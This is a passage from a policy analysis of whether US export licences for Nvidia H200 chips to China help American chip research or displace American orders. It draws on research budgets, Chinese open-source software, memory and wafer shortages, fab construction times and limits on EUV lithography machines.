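The fall in research follows directly from Long's assumption that research stays at the same share of revenue. American chip firms spent 17.7% of their revenue on research in 2024, and Long applies that percentage to the lost sales, so a 24% fall in revenue produces a 24% fall in research. Long calls this conservative because firms usually cut research by more than their sales fall. But Nvidia's research rose from 20% of revenue to 27% in fiscal 2023. Applying 17.7% to Nvidia's sales of approved chips would also give over three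 times as much research as the 5 cents per dollar in its recent accounts.

Growth in AI has also made the model's market forecast out of date. Long expected American chip firms to have combined revenue of about $396 billion after five years, even with full access to China. Nvidia alone now sells at a rate of $463 billion a year, though that figure includes networking equipment and complete servers.

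ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists donors on both sides of the dispute. Nvidia, Intel, Qualcomm, TSMC and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade group, might all gain from looser controls, while Anthropic supports the controls.

An earlier forecast, Boston Consulting Group's *Restricting Trade with China Could End United States Semiconductor Leadership* (2020), is more alarming. The Semiconductor Industry Association commissioned it, but BCG says that it alone was responsible for the conclusions. BCG forecast that American chip firms would lose 18 percentage points of the world market and 37% of their revenue in a complete break with China. A U.S. Chamber of Commerce factsheet puts that loss at $83 billion a year and 124,000 jobs. Long cites BCG's estimate that research spending would fall by $12 billion, or 30%.

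The complete break never happened. In 2024 American firms still supplied half of the chips that China bought, so BCG's milder scenario is the fairer test. In that scenario, BCG assumed that the restrictions of early 2020 would stay in place and forecast that American firms would lose 8 points of market share and 16% of revenue within three to five years. The restrictions became much tighter, yet the American market share rose from 48% in 2018 to 50.4% in 2024. BCG's figures imply that the industry's research budget was about $40 billion at the time of the forecast, and by 2024 it was $56 billion.

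BCG could not have foreseen the AI boom, which may have hidden losses. Most of the growth in American chip revenue came from Nvidia, whose sales rose from $12 billion to $130 billion over roughly the same period. BCG's warning may have been more accurate for the rest of the industry.

Research spending grew faster at chip firms affected by the AI chip controls than at other chip firms. *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, by Andreas Schumacher of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, covers the 30 companies in a leading index of chip shares. Schumacher used what managers told investors to sort the companies into affected and unaffected firms. Affected firms spent 68% more on research in the two years after the October 2022 rule than in the two years before, compared with 27% more at the others. After the United States blacklisted Huawei in 2019, both groups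 raised research spending by about 30%.

This doesn't show that controls encourage research. The firms that the 2022 rule affected were also the ones that gained most from the AI boom, as Schumacher points out, and they might have raised research spending even more without the controls. The sample also includes only companies in the index in September 2024, so it leaves out any that had shrunk too much to qualify. But the two-thirds growth in leading firms' research budgets would be hard to explain if the controls had badly damaged their research.

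### Nvidia, smaller suppliers and toolmakers

The average supplier in the New York Fed's study differs from Nvidia in two important ways. It lost Chinese customers and could not replace them, while Nvidia said it was short of chips. After a blacklisting, banks cut term loans to affected suppliers and charged them higher interest, but Nvidia does not need such loans to pay for research. The study's accounts also end in 2022, before most of the growth in demand for AI chips.

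The findings are more likely to hold for a small supplier with one or two large Chinese customers. Such a firm may have little cash and few other buyers for a specialised part, so a lost contract can force it to cut staff. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* notes that American chip firms spent nearly $50 billion on capital in 2022 and need large sales to recover such costs. This need applies mainly to companies with their own factories, such as Intel and Micron, and much less to Nvidia.

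Toolmakers, the companies that build chipmaking machines, depend on China far more than Nvidia does. In their 2024 fiscal years, China provided 37% of revenue at Applied Materials, 42% at Lam Research and 43% at KLA, the three largest American toolmakers. They sell to few chipmakers, so they cannot easily replace a Chinese customer. But Applied Materials paid its shareholders about $5 billion that year, more than the $3.2 billion it spent on research, so the largest toolmakers could lose some sales without cutting research.

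AMD falls between these cases. It spent a quarter of its 2024 revenue on research and earned about a quarter of that revenue in China, so a dollar of Chinese sales probably pays for more research at AMD than at Nvidia. The 2025 block on its MI308 chip was expected to cost AMD up to $800 million in write-offs, compared with a 2024 research budget of $6.5 billion.

Toolmakers' losses are relevant to export controls on chipmaking machines, not to controls on chips. Selling an H200 to China earns money for Nvidia and TSMC, but only looser controls on machines would give Applied Materials back a Chinese customer.

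### Open software from Chinese developers

American firms get software from China as well as money, because Chinese developers write software for Nvidia's chips and publish much of it for anyone to use. Huang told Patel that China contributes more open-source software and more open models than any other country, and that this work runs on American technology. He gave no figures. The claim about models is easy to believe, since the best open-weight models are Chinese.

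Some of this software is useful. In February 2025 DeepSeek published several programs it had written for Nvidia's Hopper chips. One speeds up the attention step, in which a model relates each word to earlier ones. Another speeds up 8-bit multiplication, and a third moves data between chips in mixture-of-experts models. vLLM and SGLang, which many companies use to run models, are open programs that began at American universities, and both have since added some of DeepSeek's code. In the interview, Huang named verl, a program ByteDance started for training models by trial and error, as one of the important new tools.

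Software that makes every chip more efficient works like extra compute. With a weight of 0.4 on compute, American research would speed up by about 2% if Chinese code made American chips 5% more productive. That is about four times the earlier estimate of the gain from Nvidia's extra chip research, so this return could easily be worth more than the cash.

Only part of the benefit that American researchers get from Chinese developers' work depends on new chip sales. Chinese developers already have a large stock of Nvidia chips and will keep writing code for them as long as they use them. Many of their best ideas, such as DeepSeek's compressed attention cache, work on any company's hardware. The leading American laboratories also write much of their own low-level code, so start-ups, universities and smaller cloud companies benefit most.

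Code that exists only because of the sales would have to make American chips about 33% more productive to match the 12% gain that all the approved chips would give Chinese research. A well-written program can achieve that for a single operation. Huang said that Nvidia's engineers often make a laboratory's model run 50% faster, and sometimes three times as fast. A 33% gain across laboratories that have already tuned their software is much less likely.

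The loss from ending sales would grow over time as more Chinese developers wrote their code for Huawei's chips, which DeepSeek has begun to do with V4. Selling H200s would do less to prevent this than selling newer chips. DeepSeek's fastest code relies on instructions specific to Hopper chips such as the H200, and programmers have to rewrite parts of it for the newer Blackwell chips. Chinese developers who can buy only older chips will mostly tune their software for hardware that American laboratories are replacing.

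## Market evidence: does a chip sold to China come out of an American order?

Nvidia earns extra money from a Chinese order only if it could not have sold the same factory output to someone else. When factories are full, making a chip for China delays another customer's chip. But factories are rarely full at every stage, and a shortage of one part doesn't limit production of chips that don't use it.

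### What an H200 shares with newer chips

In 2026 Nvidia sold two newer generations of AI chip alongside the H200: Blackwell, whose top model is the B300, and Rubin, which began shipping in volume in the autumn.

| Input | H200 | B300 (Blackwell) | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers at TSMC | 4N, a variant of the 5-nanometre node | 4NP, a close relative of 4N | N3P, a 3-nanometre node |
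| High-bandwidth memory | 141 GB of HBM3E | 288 GB of HBM3E | 288 GB of HBM4 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, or an outside firm such as Amkor | mostly TSMC | mostly TSMC |

H200s and B300s compete for nearly all the same manufacturing inputs. Two H200s need about as much processor silicon and memory as one B300, but the B300 does roughly 2.4 times as much arithmetic as one H200. If Nvidia makes two H200s for China instead of one B300 for an American laboratory, the laboratory loses slightly more compute than China gains.

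The overlap with Rubin is mainly in memory. HBM3E and HBM4 are different products, but the same three companies make both from the same kind of DRAM wafers. The wafers used for one Rubin chip's memory would supply the memory for two or three H200s.

Selling an H200 to China takes nothing away from American buyers if the chip comes from old stock that none of them wants, if every input needed to make it is in surplus, or if the next American buyer in line has no building with power to run it.

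### What was scarce in 2025 and 2026

The best-documented shortage, of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers, barely affects the H200, which doesn't use that node. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, chip analysts Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) name these wafers as one of the biggest limits on AI chips. They expected AI to take just under 60% of them in 2026 and 86% in 2027, and TSMC to run the lines beyond their nominal capacity. However, TSMC was moving some 3-nanometre production steps to other fabs, so H200 orders could still compete with Rubin for capacity if those fabs also make H200s.

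Memory, which every accelerator needs, was also scarce. Figures from Chiam and colleagues imply demand for about 35 billion gigabits of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026. If the 880,000 chips that BIS approved for China were all newly made H200s, they would need about 3% of that, enough to equip some 440,000 B300s. The 3.4 million chips that companies applied to sell would need about 11%.

Some of that memory could come from phones and PCs instead of American AI orders. HBM takes about three times as many wafers per bit as ordinary DRAM, so a fall of about 3% in consumer device shipments would free enough wafers for all the approved chips. But ordinary DRAM had become so expensive that memory makers earned about as much from it as from HBM. They had little reason to switch wafers to HBM unless Nvidia and other chip designers paid more.

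Packaging was the smallest constraint on supply. It had limited AI chip production in earlier years, but by March 2026 the shortage was easing, and Nvidia had hired Amkor to package H200s bound for China.

Demand for computing time was strong throughout. In November 2025, NVIDIA (2025) quoted Huang saying cloud companies' accelerators were sold out, and TrendForce reported that even chips two generations old were fully used. A year later, Nvidia told investors that customers renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper chips were paying up to twice the original price, according to Eastmoney's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of the earnings call.

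These figures describe chips already in data centres, so they don't prove that Nvidia was unable to fill new orders. In September 2025, Nvidia said that cloud companies could rent out every H100 and H200 they had, but that it had more than enough of both to fill every new order without delay. It also denied that making the H20 for China had reduced the supply of other chips. That December, a spokesperson said that the H200 sales to China would not affect supply to American customers.

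Nvidia wanted the licences, so it had an incentive to make this claim. The claim is believable for Hopper chips, which most large buyers had stopped ordering in favour of Blackwell. It is harder to believe for large numbers of newly made H200s, because Huang said in April 2026 that Nvidia was short of chips.

Shortages of power and buildings weaken the case that sales to China displace American orders, since an American company that can't install a chip loses nothing when China gets it. Huang told Patel that energy limited American computing. This limit may be loosening, at least for the largest buyers. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) notes that the big cloud companies got Rubin systems running in about a month, half the time the previous generation took. As customers install chips faster, chip supply is more likely to be what limits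 them.

### How Nvidia decides who gets chips

In most markets, a shortage raises the price until some buyers drop out. Huang told Patel that Nvidia never sells to the highest bidder. It sets a price and fills orders first come, first served, although it may serve another customer first if a buyer's data centre isn't ready. He said raising prices when demand is high is bad business practice, because customers need to be able to depend on a quote.

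Under this system, sales to China displace other orders by delaying them. If all 880,000 approved chips had been new H200s at the front of the queue, they would have used about three weeks of the American output that the Institute for Progress forecast for 2026. The delay for Nvidia's customers would have been longer, because that forecast includes chips from other American designers.

With fixed prices, an American laboratory also can't keep its place in the queue by offering more money. If a Chinese company orders first, it gets its chips first, even if the laboratory values them more.

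In November 2026 Nvidia described a similar policy to investors. Eastmoney reports that all customers pay the same prices and that Nvidia gives priority to those with sites and funding in place. Applied literally, this priority rule would favour China, where Huang says fully powered data centres stand empty. But he also told Patel that American laboratories get the first chance to buy Nvidia's newest technology. The two accounts are compatible if Nvidia offers new products to American laboratories first and then fills orders by date and readiness. No public record of the queue exists to check either account.

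Nvidia also turns some buyers away for political reasons. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* that Nvidia told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, which limits how much computing power they can rent to Chinese customers.

Not every chip withheld from China would go to an American buyer. The Institute for Progress assumed that three-quarters would. If that is right, each H200 sold to China that displaces half a B300 would leave the United States with about 0.9 fewer H100-equivalents.

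### Old stock or new production

In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 Hopper chips in stock, mostly H200s. Nvidia planned to fill the first Chinese orders from stock and had asked TSMC to make more.

It is unclear how many new chips TSMC made for China. By November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to the Reuters report *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026). Nvidia's revenue from China could account for about 89,000 more, which would bring the total close to the original stock, though this could be a coincidence. Amkor assembled some H200s after the policy changed, but it may have used processors that TSMC had made earlier.

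If most of the chips did come from stock, they took few wafers or memory stacks from Blackwell or Rubin. Selling them to China could still have left American buyers with fewer chips, because Hopper rents were rising and a smaller cloud company might have bought them. But Nvidia was free to sell the chips in the United States throughout 2025 and still had 700,000 left at the end of the year.

The chips in Hong Kong are the clearest waste, because neither country's researchers were using them. They have more than half the computing power that OpenAI had in October 2025. If Nvidia still owns them, it may be able to sell them elsewhere, but the report does not name the owner.

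### Did other customers replace China?

*Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn* (Wraight, 2026) reports that Nvidia's revenue forecast for the next quarter, excluding China, is $14.2 billion above the quarter just ended. The forecast covers an extra week, and over the usual thirteen weeks the rise is about $5 billion. That is about twice the $2.4 billion of licensed sales that Nvidia was giving up.

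This doesn't prove that other customers bought the same chips. Most of the growth comes from Rubin, which would have grown anyway, and a customer waiting for Rubin may not want an H200. According to AsiaOne, Kress gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent. Beijing's import restrictions could explain the halt even if there was no shortage.

Kress also raised the growth forecast for the next fiscal year on the call, partly because suppliers had promised more support, Eastmoney reports. This is better evidence of displacement, because if extra supply leads directly to extra sales, Nvidia has customers waiting, and new production for China would probably delay some of their orders.

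### The GAIN AI Act

The proposed GAIN AI Act (Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence) would have given American buyers first refusal on advanced chips. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, sponsored it with support from Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and the Senate included it in the annual defence bill it passed in October 2025.

A company that wanted to export advanced AI chips to China or another country under a US arms embargo would have had to certify that:

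- American buyers had been offered the chips first;
- it had no backlog of American orders;
- the export would not create a backlog;
- the foreign buyer was not getting better terms than American customers.

Supporters argued that American start-ups and universities should not have to wait while scarce chips went to a rival country. They could also argue that if Nvidia was right that sales to China delayed nobody, the certificate would be little burden to it. Microsoft backed the bill publicly, and Amazon reportedly did so in private. Both buy Nvidia chips in huge numbers and compete with Chinese cloud companies, so they stood to gain from having their orders filled first.

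Nvidia replied that it never deprived American customers to serve others, so the bill addressed a problem that did not exist. The company also warned that the rules would restrict competition in ordinary computing chips. Huang said in December 2025 that the bill would hurt the United States even more than the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule.

The bill's effect would have depended on how scarce chips were. In a glut, Americans would decline the offer and sales to China would go ahead. In a severe shortage, with Nvidia holding its prices below what buyers would pay, Americans might claim every chip, and the right of first refusal would amount to a ban on sales to China. A Chinese company also couldn't plan a data centre around an order that any American could take over. That uncertainty, which supporters might call the bill's purpose, makes the measure much more restrictive than it sounds.

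Negotiators from the House and Senate left the act out of the final defence bill in December 2025. BIS adopted part of the idea in January 2026, when it began requiring certificates, but these give American buyers no right to claim the chips.

### Profit when the chips would have sold anyway

Suppose Nvidia sells an H200 in China for $27,000, the price Reuters reported, and a B300 in the United States for $50,000, a round number chosen for this example. Suppose also that production costs are 30% of each price and that Nvidia bears the whole 25% payment to the US government on the Chinese sale.

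Nvidia earns $12,150 on each H200 it sells to China, after $8,100 in production costs and $6,750 paid to the US government. The same wafers and memory would make half a B300, and Nvidia would earn $17,500 on that half. If the H200 displaces it, Nvidia earns $5,350 less by selling to China. It would have to charge about $34,000 for the H200 to earn the same amount.

The table applies this to the 880,000 approved chips. It uses an estimate of about 27 million H100-equivalents for American compute at the end of 2026, based on the Epoch AI and Institute for Progress figures, and a weight of 0.4 for compute in research.

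| Share of chips that displace other orders | Nvidia's extra profit | Slowdown in American research |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10.7 billion | none |
| 25% | $6.8 billion | 0.3% |
| 50% | $3.0 billion | 0.6% |
| 75% | −$0.9 billion | 0.9% |
| 100% | −$4.7 billion | 1.2% |

The sales stop adding to Nvidia's profit once about 69% of the chips displace other orders. Chinese research speeds up by about 12% in every row, so displacement matters much more for Nvidia's profit than for the comparison between the two countries.

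The calculation is different for chips from old stock, because Nvidia has already paid to make them. If nobody else wants one, selling it to China for $27,000 brings in $20,250 after the government's share. If an American buyer would have paid the same price, Nvidia earns $6,750 less by selling to China.

Nvidia lobbied hard for these sales, which suggests that it expected few of them to displace other orders, or that it valued its place in the Chinese market enough to accept less profit. Such an expectation was probably right for the approved chips, because existing stock covered about four-fifths of them. The 3.4 million chips in the licence applications would have needed mostly new production, and because memory was scarce, many more of them would have displaced other customers' orders.

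## Construction records: how long new chip capacity takes

A chip sold to China stops displacing other orders once factories can make enough for everyone. How soon that can happen depends on the lead time, which runs from the decision to add capacity to the first chips produced. Lead times for recent factories have been about two years in Taiwan and more than four in Arizona, and output keeps rising for a year or two after the first chips.

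### The stages of a new fab

An advanced fab costs more than $20 billion, according to figures from Exyte, a German company that builds fabs, reported in Semiconductor Digest. The building accounts for $4 billion to $6 billion of that. Most of the rest pays for about 2,000 machines, each with about 50 connections for power, gases, water and other supplies. The machines stand in a clean room, where the air is heavily filtered because a speck of dust can ruin a chip.

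| Stage | What happens | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | the chipmaker weighs its customers' forecasts and approves the money | talks with customers start two to three years ahead |
| Site, design and permits | the company buys land, designs the fab and applies for permits | 5 months at Kumamoto, 11 months in Arizona |
| Building and clean room | builders put up the shell and fit it out | 18 to 20 months |
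| Machine delivery | suppliers install and adjust the machines | up to a year, or 16 months at the first Arizona fab |
| Test production | engineers run trial wafers and customers approve the results | about half a year |
| Rising yield and full output | the share of working chips rises and the company adds machines | one to two years |

These stages overlap. A chipmaker orders machines long before the building is ready, and it can start production in one part of a fab while installing machines in another. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman, usually allows about a year from the arrival of the first machines to production, according to a Korean news report posted on SemiWiki, a chip industry forum.

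In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei told investors that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output. Three months later, in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he gave a figure of more than five years. That figure includes developing the manufacturing process and the customer's chip, so the earlier estimate of three to five years is the right guide for adding capacity on an existing process node.

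### Construction times by country

*No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a policy brief for Georgetown's CSET, has the largest set of construction records. It covers 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. On average, they took 682 days, a little under two years, to go from the start of construction to the start of production.

| Region | Average days from construction to production |
|---|---|
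| Japan | 584 |
| South Korea | 620 |
| Taiwan | 654 |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 |
| China | 701 |
| Americas | 736 |
| Southeast Asia | 781 |

The gap in construction time between Taiwan and the United States grew between the 1990s and the 2010s. American fabs took an average of 665 days to build in the 1990s and 918 days in the 2010s, while Taiwanese fabs took 642 days in the 2010s. Companies built only 22 new fabs in the United States in the 2010s, compared with 95 in China, so a few slow projects could have raised the American average.

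VerWey blames American permit rules for part of the slowdown. But the count of days begins when construction starts, so it excludes the time spent getting the permits a company needs before it can build. Other causes, such as a shortage of experienced builders, must explain some of the extra 250 days. The count ends when production first starts, and the data exclude extensions to existing fabs, which TSMC and Samsung often use to add capacity.

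Exyte's newer figures include design and permits. Herbert Blaschitz, an executive there, put the time from design to the first wafers at 38 months in the United States and 34 in Europe. He said one very large fab in Taiwan took about 20 months. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* attributes the difference to slow permits and to American crews not working around the clock. Blaschitz also stressed the experience of Taiwanese builders, who do the same job so often that they need far less detailed drawings. Exyte may gain from making Western construction look inefficient, since Blaschitz recommended digital planning methods as the remedy, but the data from the 2010s point in the same direction.

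### TSMC's fabs in Arizona, Japan and Taiwan

TSMC's announcements provide a check on these averages. The table shows the time from public announcement to volume production, using the company's latest target where production has not begun.

| Fab | Process node | Announced | Volume production | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first | 4 nm | May 2020 | late 2024 | 4½ years |
| Arizona, second | 3 nm | December 2022 | third quarter of 2027 (target) | 4¾ years |
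| Arizona, third | 2 nm and newer | April 2024 | by the end of the decade (target) | up to 6½ years |
| Kumamoto, first | 12 to 28 nm | November 2021 | December 2024 | 3 years |
| Kumamoto, second | 3 nm | February 2024 | 2028 (target) | 4 to 5 years |
| Tainan, latest | 3 nm | October 2026 | first half of 2028 (target) | 1¼ to 1¾ years |

TSMC began building its first Arizona fab in April 2021 and moved in the first machines in December 2022. It had planned to start production in 2024, but in July 2023 it postponed the start to 2025 because it could not find enough skilled workers to install the equipment. Test production began in April 2024, and volume production followed late that year. The fab took about 1,300 days to go from construction to production, 40% longer than the American average for the 2010s. Its yields match those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces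 additional 100 billion investment in Arizona*.

Wei told investors in April 2025 that TSMC had finished the building for its second Arizona fab ahead of schedule, according to ABC15's *TSMC finishes construction of second chip factory ahead of schedule*. But TSMC planned to move in equipment only in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). The fab will therefore start production more than two years after TSMC declared the building complete.

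In 2022 TSMC aimed to start production at its second Arizona fab in 2026, but it later delayed the start to 2028. In January 2026 it moved the date up to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). Strong demand can therefore speed up a fab already under construction, in this case by several months to a year.

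TSMC plans to move machines into its third Arizona fab in September 2027, and had begun preparing the site for the fourth by July 2026. It broke ground on the fifth on 4 December without giving a production date, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). TSMC began early work on its first advanced-packaging plant in Arizona only in 2026.

The Tainan fab looks much faster than the others, partly because TSMC announces Taiwanese fabs later in the process. In April 2026 it announced another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, which it expects to start production in the first half of 2027. That would be impossible if work had begun with the announcement. Tainan also has a real advantage, because builders, suppliers and engineers are already there. TSMC has completed 20 wafer fabs and packaging and testing plants in the city, according to Evertiq's *TSMC to build another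 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026).

TSMC is also adding 3-nanometre output without a new building by converting some of its 5-nanometre machines and sharing capacity among its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre lines. Conversion is quicker than construction, but each converted machine reduces the supply of wafers from the 5-nanometre family, which Nvidia's H200 uses.

### New memory capacity

Some recent projects by memory makers have been faster and others slower. In April 2024 SK Hynix decided to build M15X, a fab at its existing site in Cheongju, South Korea, to make DRAM for high-bandwidth memory. It opened the clean room 18 months later, in October 2025. In January 2026 an SK Hynix executive told Reuters that the company would start feeding in wafers in February, 22 months after the decision. Much of the preparation was already complete because SK Hynix had first planned the building in 2022, then put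 it on hold during a slump in memory prices.

SK Hynix's new site at Yongin, near Seoul, took far longer. The company chose it in February 2019 but did not start building the first fab until February 2025, after disputes over permits and water. Construction then went at the usual Korean pace. SK Hynix planned to open the clean room in May 2027, but the executive said in January 2026 that it would open three months early.

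Micron announced a large DRAM fab in Boise, Idaho, in September 2022. In December 2025 it expected the first wafers in mid-2027, nearly five years after the announcement. It expected a second fab there to start operating by the end of 2028, and Samsung planned to open its next line at Pyeongtaek in 2028. Memory supply should therefore rise in steps from 2026 to 2028, with the largest additions in 2027 and 2028. Chips from the first wafers will reach accelerators some time later, because the memory maker has to stack them and the customer has to test the stacks.

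### The limit set by lithography machines

A new fab for leading chips also needs EUV machines from ASML. The best-known estimate of how much these machines limit AI comes from Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, in *Dylan Patel*, a March 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He calculated how many machines it takes to make enough of Nvidia's Rubin chips to fill a data centre that draws a gigawatt of power.

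1. A gigawatt of Rubin chips needs about 55,000 wafers at 3 nanometres, 6,000 at 5 nanometres and 170,000 of DRAM.
2. Each 3-nanometre wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, once for each of its finest layers. That makes 1.1 million passes.
3. The other wafers need fewer passes each, about five on average, and bring the total to roughly 2 million.
4. A machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it makes about 590,000 passes a year.
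5. Dividing 2 million by 590,000 gives 3.4 machines, which Dylan Patel rounds up to 3.5.

Three and a half machines can therefore make a gigawatt of chips every year. They cost about $1.2 billion, while a gigawatt data centre costs about $50 billion. An AI company would gladly pay that much for more machines, so a lack of money does not limit their number.

Dylan Patel estimated that chipmakers already had 250 to 300 EUV machines. He expected ASML to make about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and slightly over 100 a year by 2030, which would bring the total to about 700. If chipmakers used all of them for AI chips, they could make enough chips each year to draw 200 gigawatts.

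That limit is well above the 20 gigawatts or so that he expected American data centres to add in 2026. But Sam Altman of OpenAI wants a gigawatt a week by 2030, or 52 a year, and Dylan Patel thinks Anthropic and Google will need about as much each. Elon Musk wants 100 gigawatts a year in space. Together these come to 256 gigawatts a year, more than the machines could supply even if they made no chips for phones or PCs.

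The result depends heavily on how fast the machines run. ASML advertises more than 200 wafers an hour for its newest standard model, though under easier conditions than those on a production line. Dylan Patel deliberately left out future speed improvements, although he expects the light source to double in power. If each machine handled 50% more wafers, 2.3 machines would be enough to make a gigawatt of chips a year, and 700 could make about 300 gigawatts.

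Dylan Patel's forecast of ASML's output already looks too low. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that ASML had planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028. Insider Monkey's *ASML Eyes 110+ EUV Tools in 2028 as AI Chip Demand Accelerates* reports that JPMorgan analysts, after meeting ASML's finance chief, said the company was looking for ways to make more than 110 EUV machines in 2028. That report is second-hand, but it is consistent with the planned increases, which would take ASML from 65 machines in 2026 to about 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028. ASML would then pass 100 machines a year about two years earlier than Patel expected.

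However, faster production raises the total number of machines only slowly, because most of those in use in 2030 will be ones that ASML delivered earlier. If ASML made 110 a year from 2028 to 2030, chipmakers would have about 755 machines at the end of the decade, 8% more than Dylan Patel's estimate of 700. If production kept growing by 30% a year, they would have about 860.

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October 2026 that even the higher planned output would not fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). Some customers were already asking to place orders for 2029 and 2030. In July, TSMC had told investors that it foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion plans, because it arranges machines with its suppliers well in advance. The two statements are consistent if TSMC has secured the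 machines for its existing plans, but any fab it has not yet planned would have to wait behind existing orders.

### Huang and Dylan Patel on bottlenecks

In the April 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Huang dismissed the idea that lithography would hold back AI. He said that a bottleneck in EUV machines, like any other, would last no more than two or three years once suppliers saw the demand. "Once you can build one, you can build ten", he said. He added that if he could convince TSMC, TSMC would convince ASML.

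Huang's example was advanced packaging, the main bottleneck of the early AI boom. Suppliers doubled capacity several times in two years, and people stopped talking about the bottleneck. He added that better chips and algorithms reduce the need for new capacity, and claimed that Blackwell was 30 to 50 times as efficient as Hopper. He worried more about energy policy and the supply of plumbers and electricians.

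Dylan Patel argues that ASML can't quickly increase production of its EUV machines because they are so hard to make. Each has four main parts: a light source, separate stages that move the pattern and the wafer, and the optics. The light source fires a laser three times at each tin droplet in a stream. The German firm Zeiss makes the mirrors, about 18 for each machine, and Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people there do this work. ASML assembles each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and reassembles it, which takes months. Companies can't train people for such work quickly, and thousands of smaller suppliers would have to expand at the same time.

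He also argues that each company in the supply chain discounts the forecast it receives. If an AI laboratory needs a certain number of chips, Nvidia plans for slightly fewer, and the companies further down plan for fewer still, sometimes only half, because they have lived through earlier booms that ended in empty factories. Once they accept that demand is real, they need years to catch up.

Wei told investors in July that he believed every customer's forecast, but "you put all the truth together, it's not a truth". TSMC therefore makes its own estimate of demand and checks the progress of its customers' data centres to make sure that chips will not sit in storage.

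Each man has a commercial interest in his position. Huang wanted export licences for China, and the case against them is weaker if chip supply can grow quickly. SemiAnalysis sells data on chip supply, which is worth more when buyers fear shortages. Events since the interviews partly support each man.

- ASML responded to demand faster than Dylan Patel expected, as Huang had predicted, but it still expects to fall short through 2028.
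- Packaging became scarce again. In July 2026 Wei said TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it limited customers' growth, three months after Huang had described it as being in fairly good shape.
- TSMC raised its 2026 capital budget from between $52 billion and $56 billion to between $60 billion and $64 billion. Wei still called the gap between supply and demand very large, and he expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030.

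Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a bottleneck. Huang means that suppliers can add a given amount of capacity within two or three years, and the construction records mostly support this, at least for Asia. Dylan Patel means that supply will still fall short of AI companies' demand, which grows while the fabs are being built. Patel's point matters more for displacement, because a chip sold to China can delay an American order as long as there is a queue, even if the queue is for many more chips.

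Chipmakers could avoid the limit on EUV machines by making AI chips on older nodes, which need few or no EUV passes. Dylan Patel thinks this could happen if compute becomes valuable enough. But he expects these chips to perform worse than their arithmetic speed suggests, because a model spread over a larger number of weaker chips spends more time moving data between them.

### From a January 2026 order to new wafers

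Suppose a Chinese company ordered H200s on 15 January 2026, the day the new export rule took effect. Nvidia could fill the order from stock. If Nvidia passed the order to TSMC instead, making the wafers would take roughly three months, and packaging and testing would take another month or two. The chips would be ready by summer, made with capacity that TSMC already had.

The order would create new capacity only if Nvidia raised its forecast and TSMC built more as a result. TSMC announced new 3-nanometre fabs in April, more Arizona fabs in July and another Tainan fab in October. The table generously assumes that the January order contributed to the July and October decisions. The early end of the Arizona date range is based on Exyte's average for American fabs, and the late end is based on TSMC's first two Arizona fabs.

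| Route | First wafers | Full output |
|---|---|---|
| Existing production line | spring 2026 | no added capacity |
| New fab in Tainan, announced October 2026 | first half of 2028 | 2029 or 2030 |
| New fab in Arizona, announced July 2026 | 2029 to 2031 | 2030 to 2033 |

The only faster route would be to speed up a fab already under construction. TSMC did this with its second Arizona fab, but it announced the change on the day the export rule took effect and cited demand from American customers as the reason.

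In the theory section, new capacity is assumed to take three years. That is a fair assumption for a fab in Taiwan, where three years falls between the first wafers and full output, but it is too short for a fab in Arizona.

If all 880,000 approved chips had arrived in mid-2026, Chinese laboratories would have had them for nearly two years before the Tainan fab started. Their research would have run about 12% faster over that period, adding close to three months of work at the old pace. American laboratories would have had no extra chips during that time.

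### Would Chinese orders change what suppliers build?

Even this timetable assumes that Chinese demand influences what TSMC builds, which is doubtful for H200s. TSMC told investors in April that it does not normally add capacity to a node once the node has reached its planned size. It made an exception for the 3-nanometre node because of AI, but it is converting some of its 5-nanometre capacity to help supply that node. More orders for H200s could persuade TSMC to convert fewer machines. That would leave less 3-nanometre capacity for Rubin chips, which American laboratories want, and would not lead to a new fab.

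The orders are also small compared with TSMC's plans. At the market section's production cost of $8,100 a chip, Nvidia would pay its suppliers about $7 billion for all the approved chips, split among TSMC, the memory makers and packaging firms. TSMC alone raised its capital budget by $8 billion in mid-2026. Based on Dylan Patel's figures, making the approved chips would occupy at most four or five EUV machines for a year, and probably fewer, because the H200's older node needs fewer passes.

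TSMC decided on that increase when very few licensed H200s were reaching China. Wei attributed the increase to AI demand from cloud companies, and the extra Arizona investment to American customers. He also said TSMC was already doing everything it could to expand. When a supplier is building as fast as it can, another customer's order lengthens the queue but doesn't change the date of the next fab.

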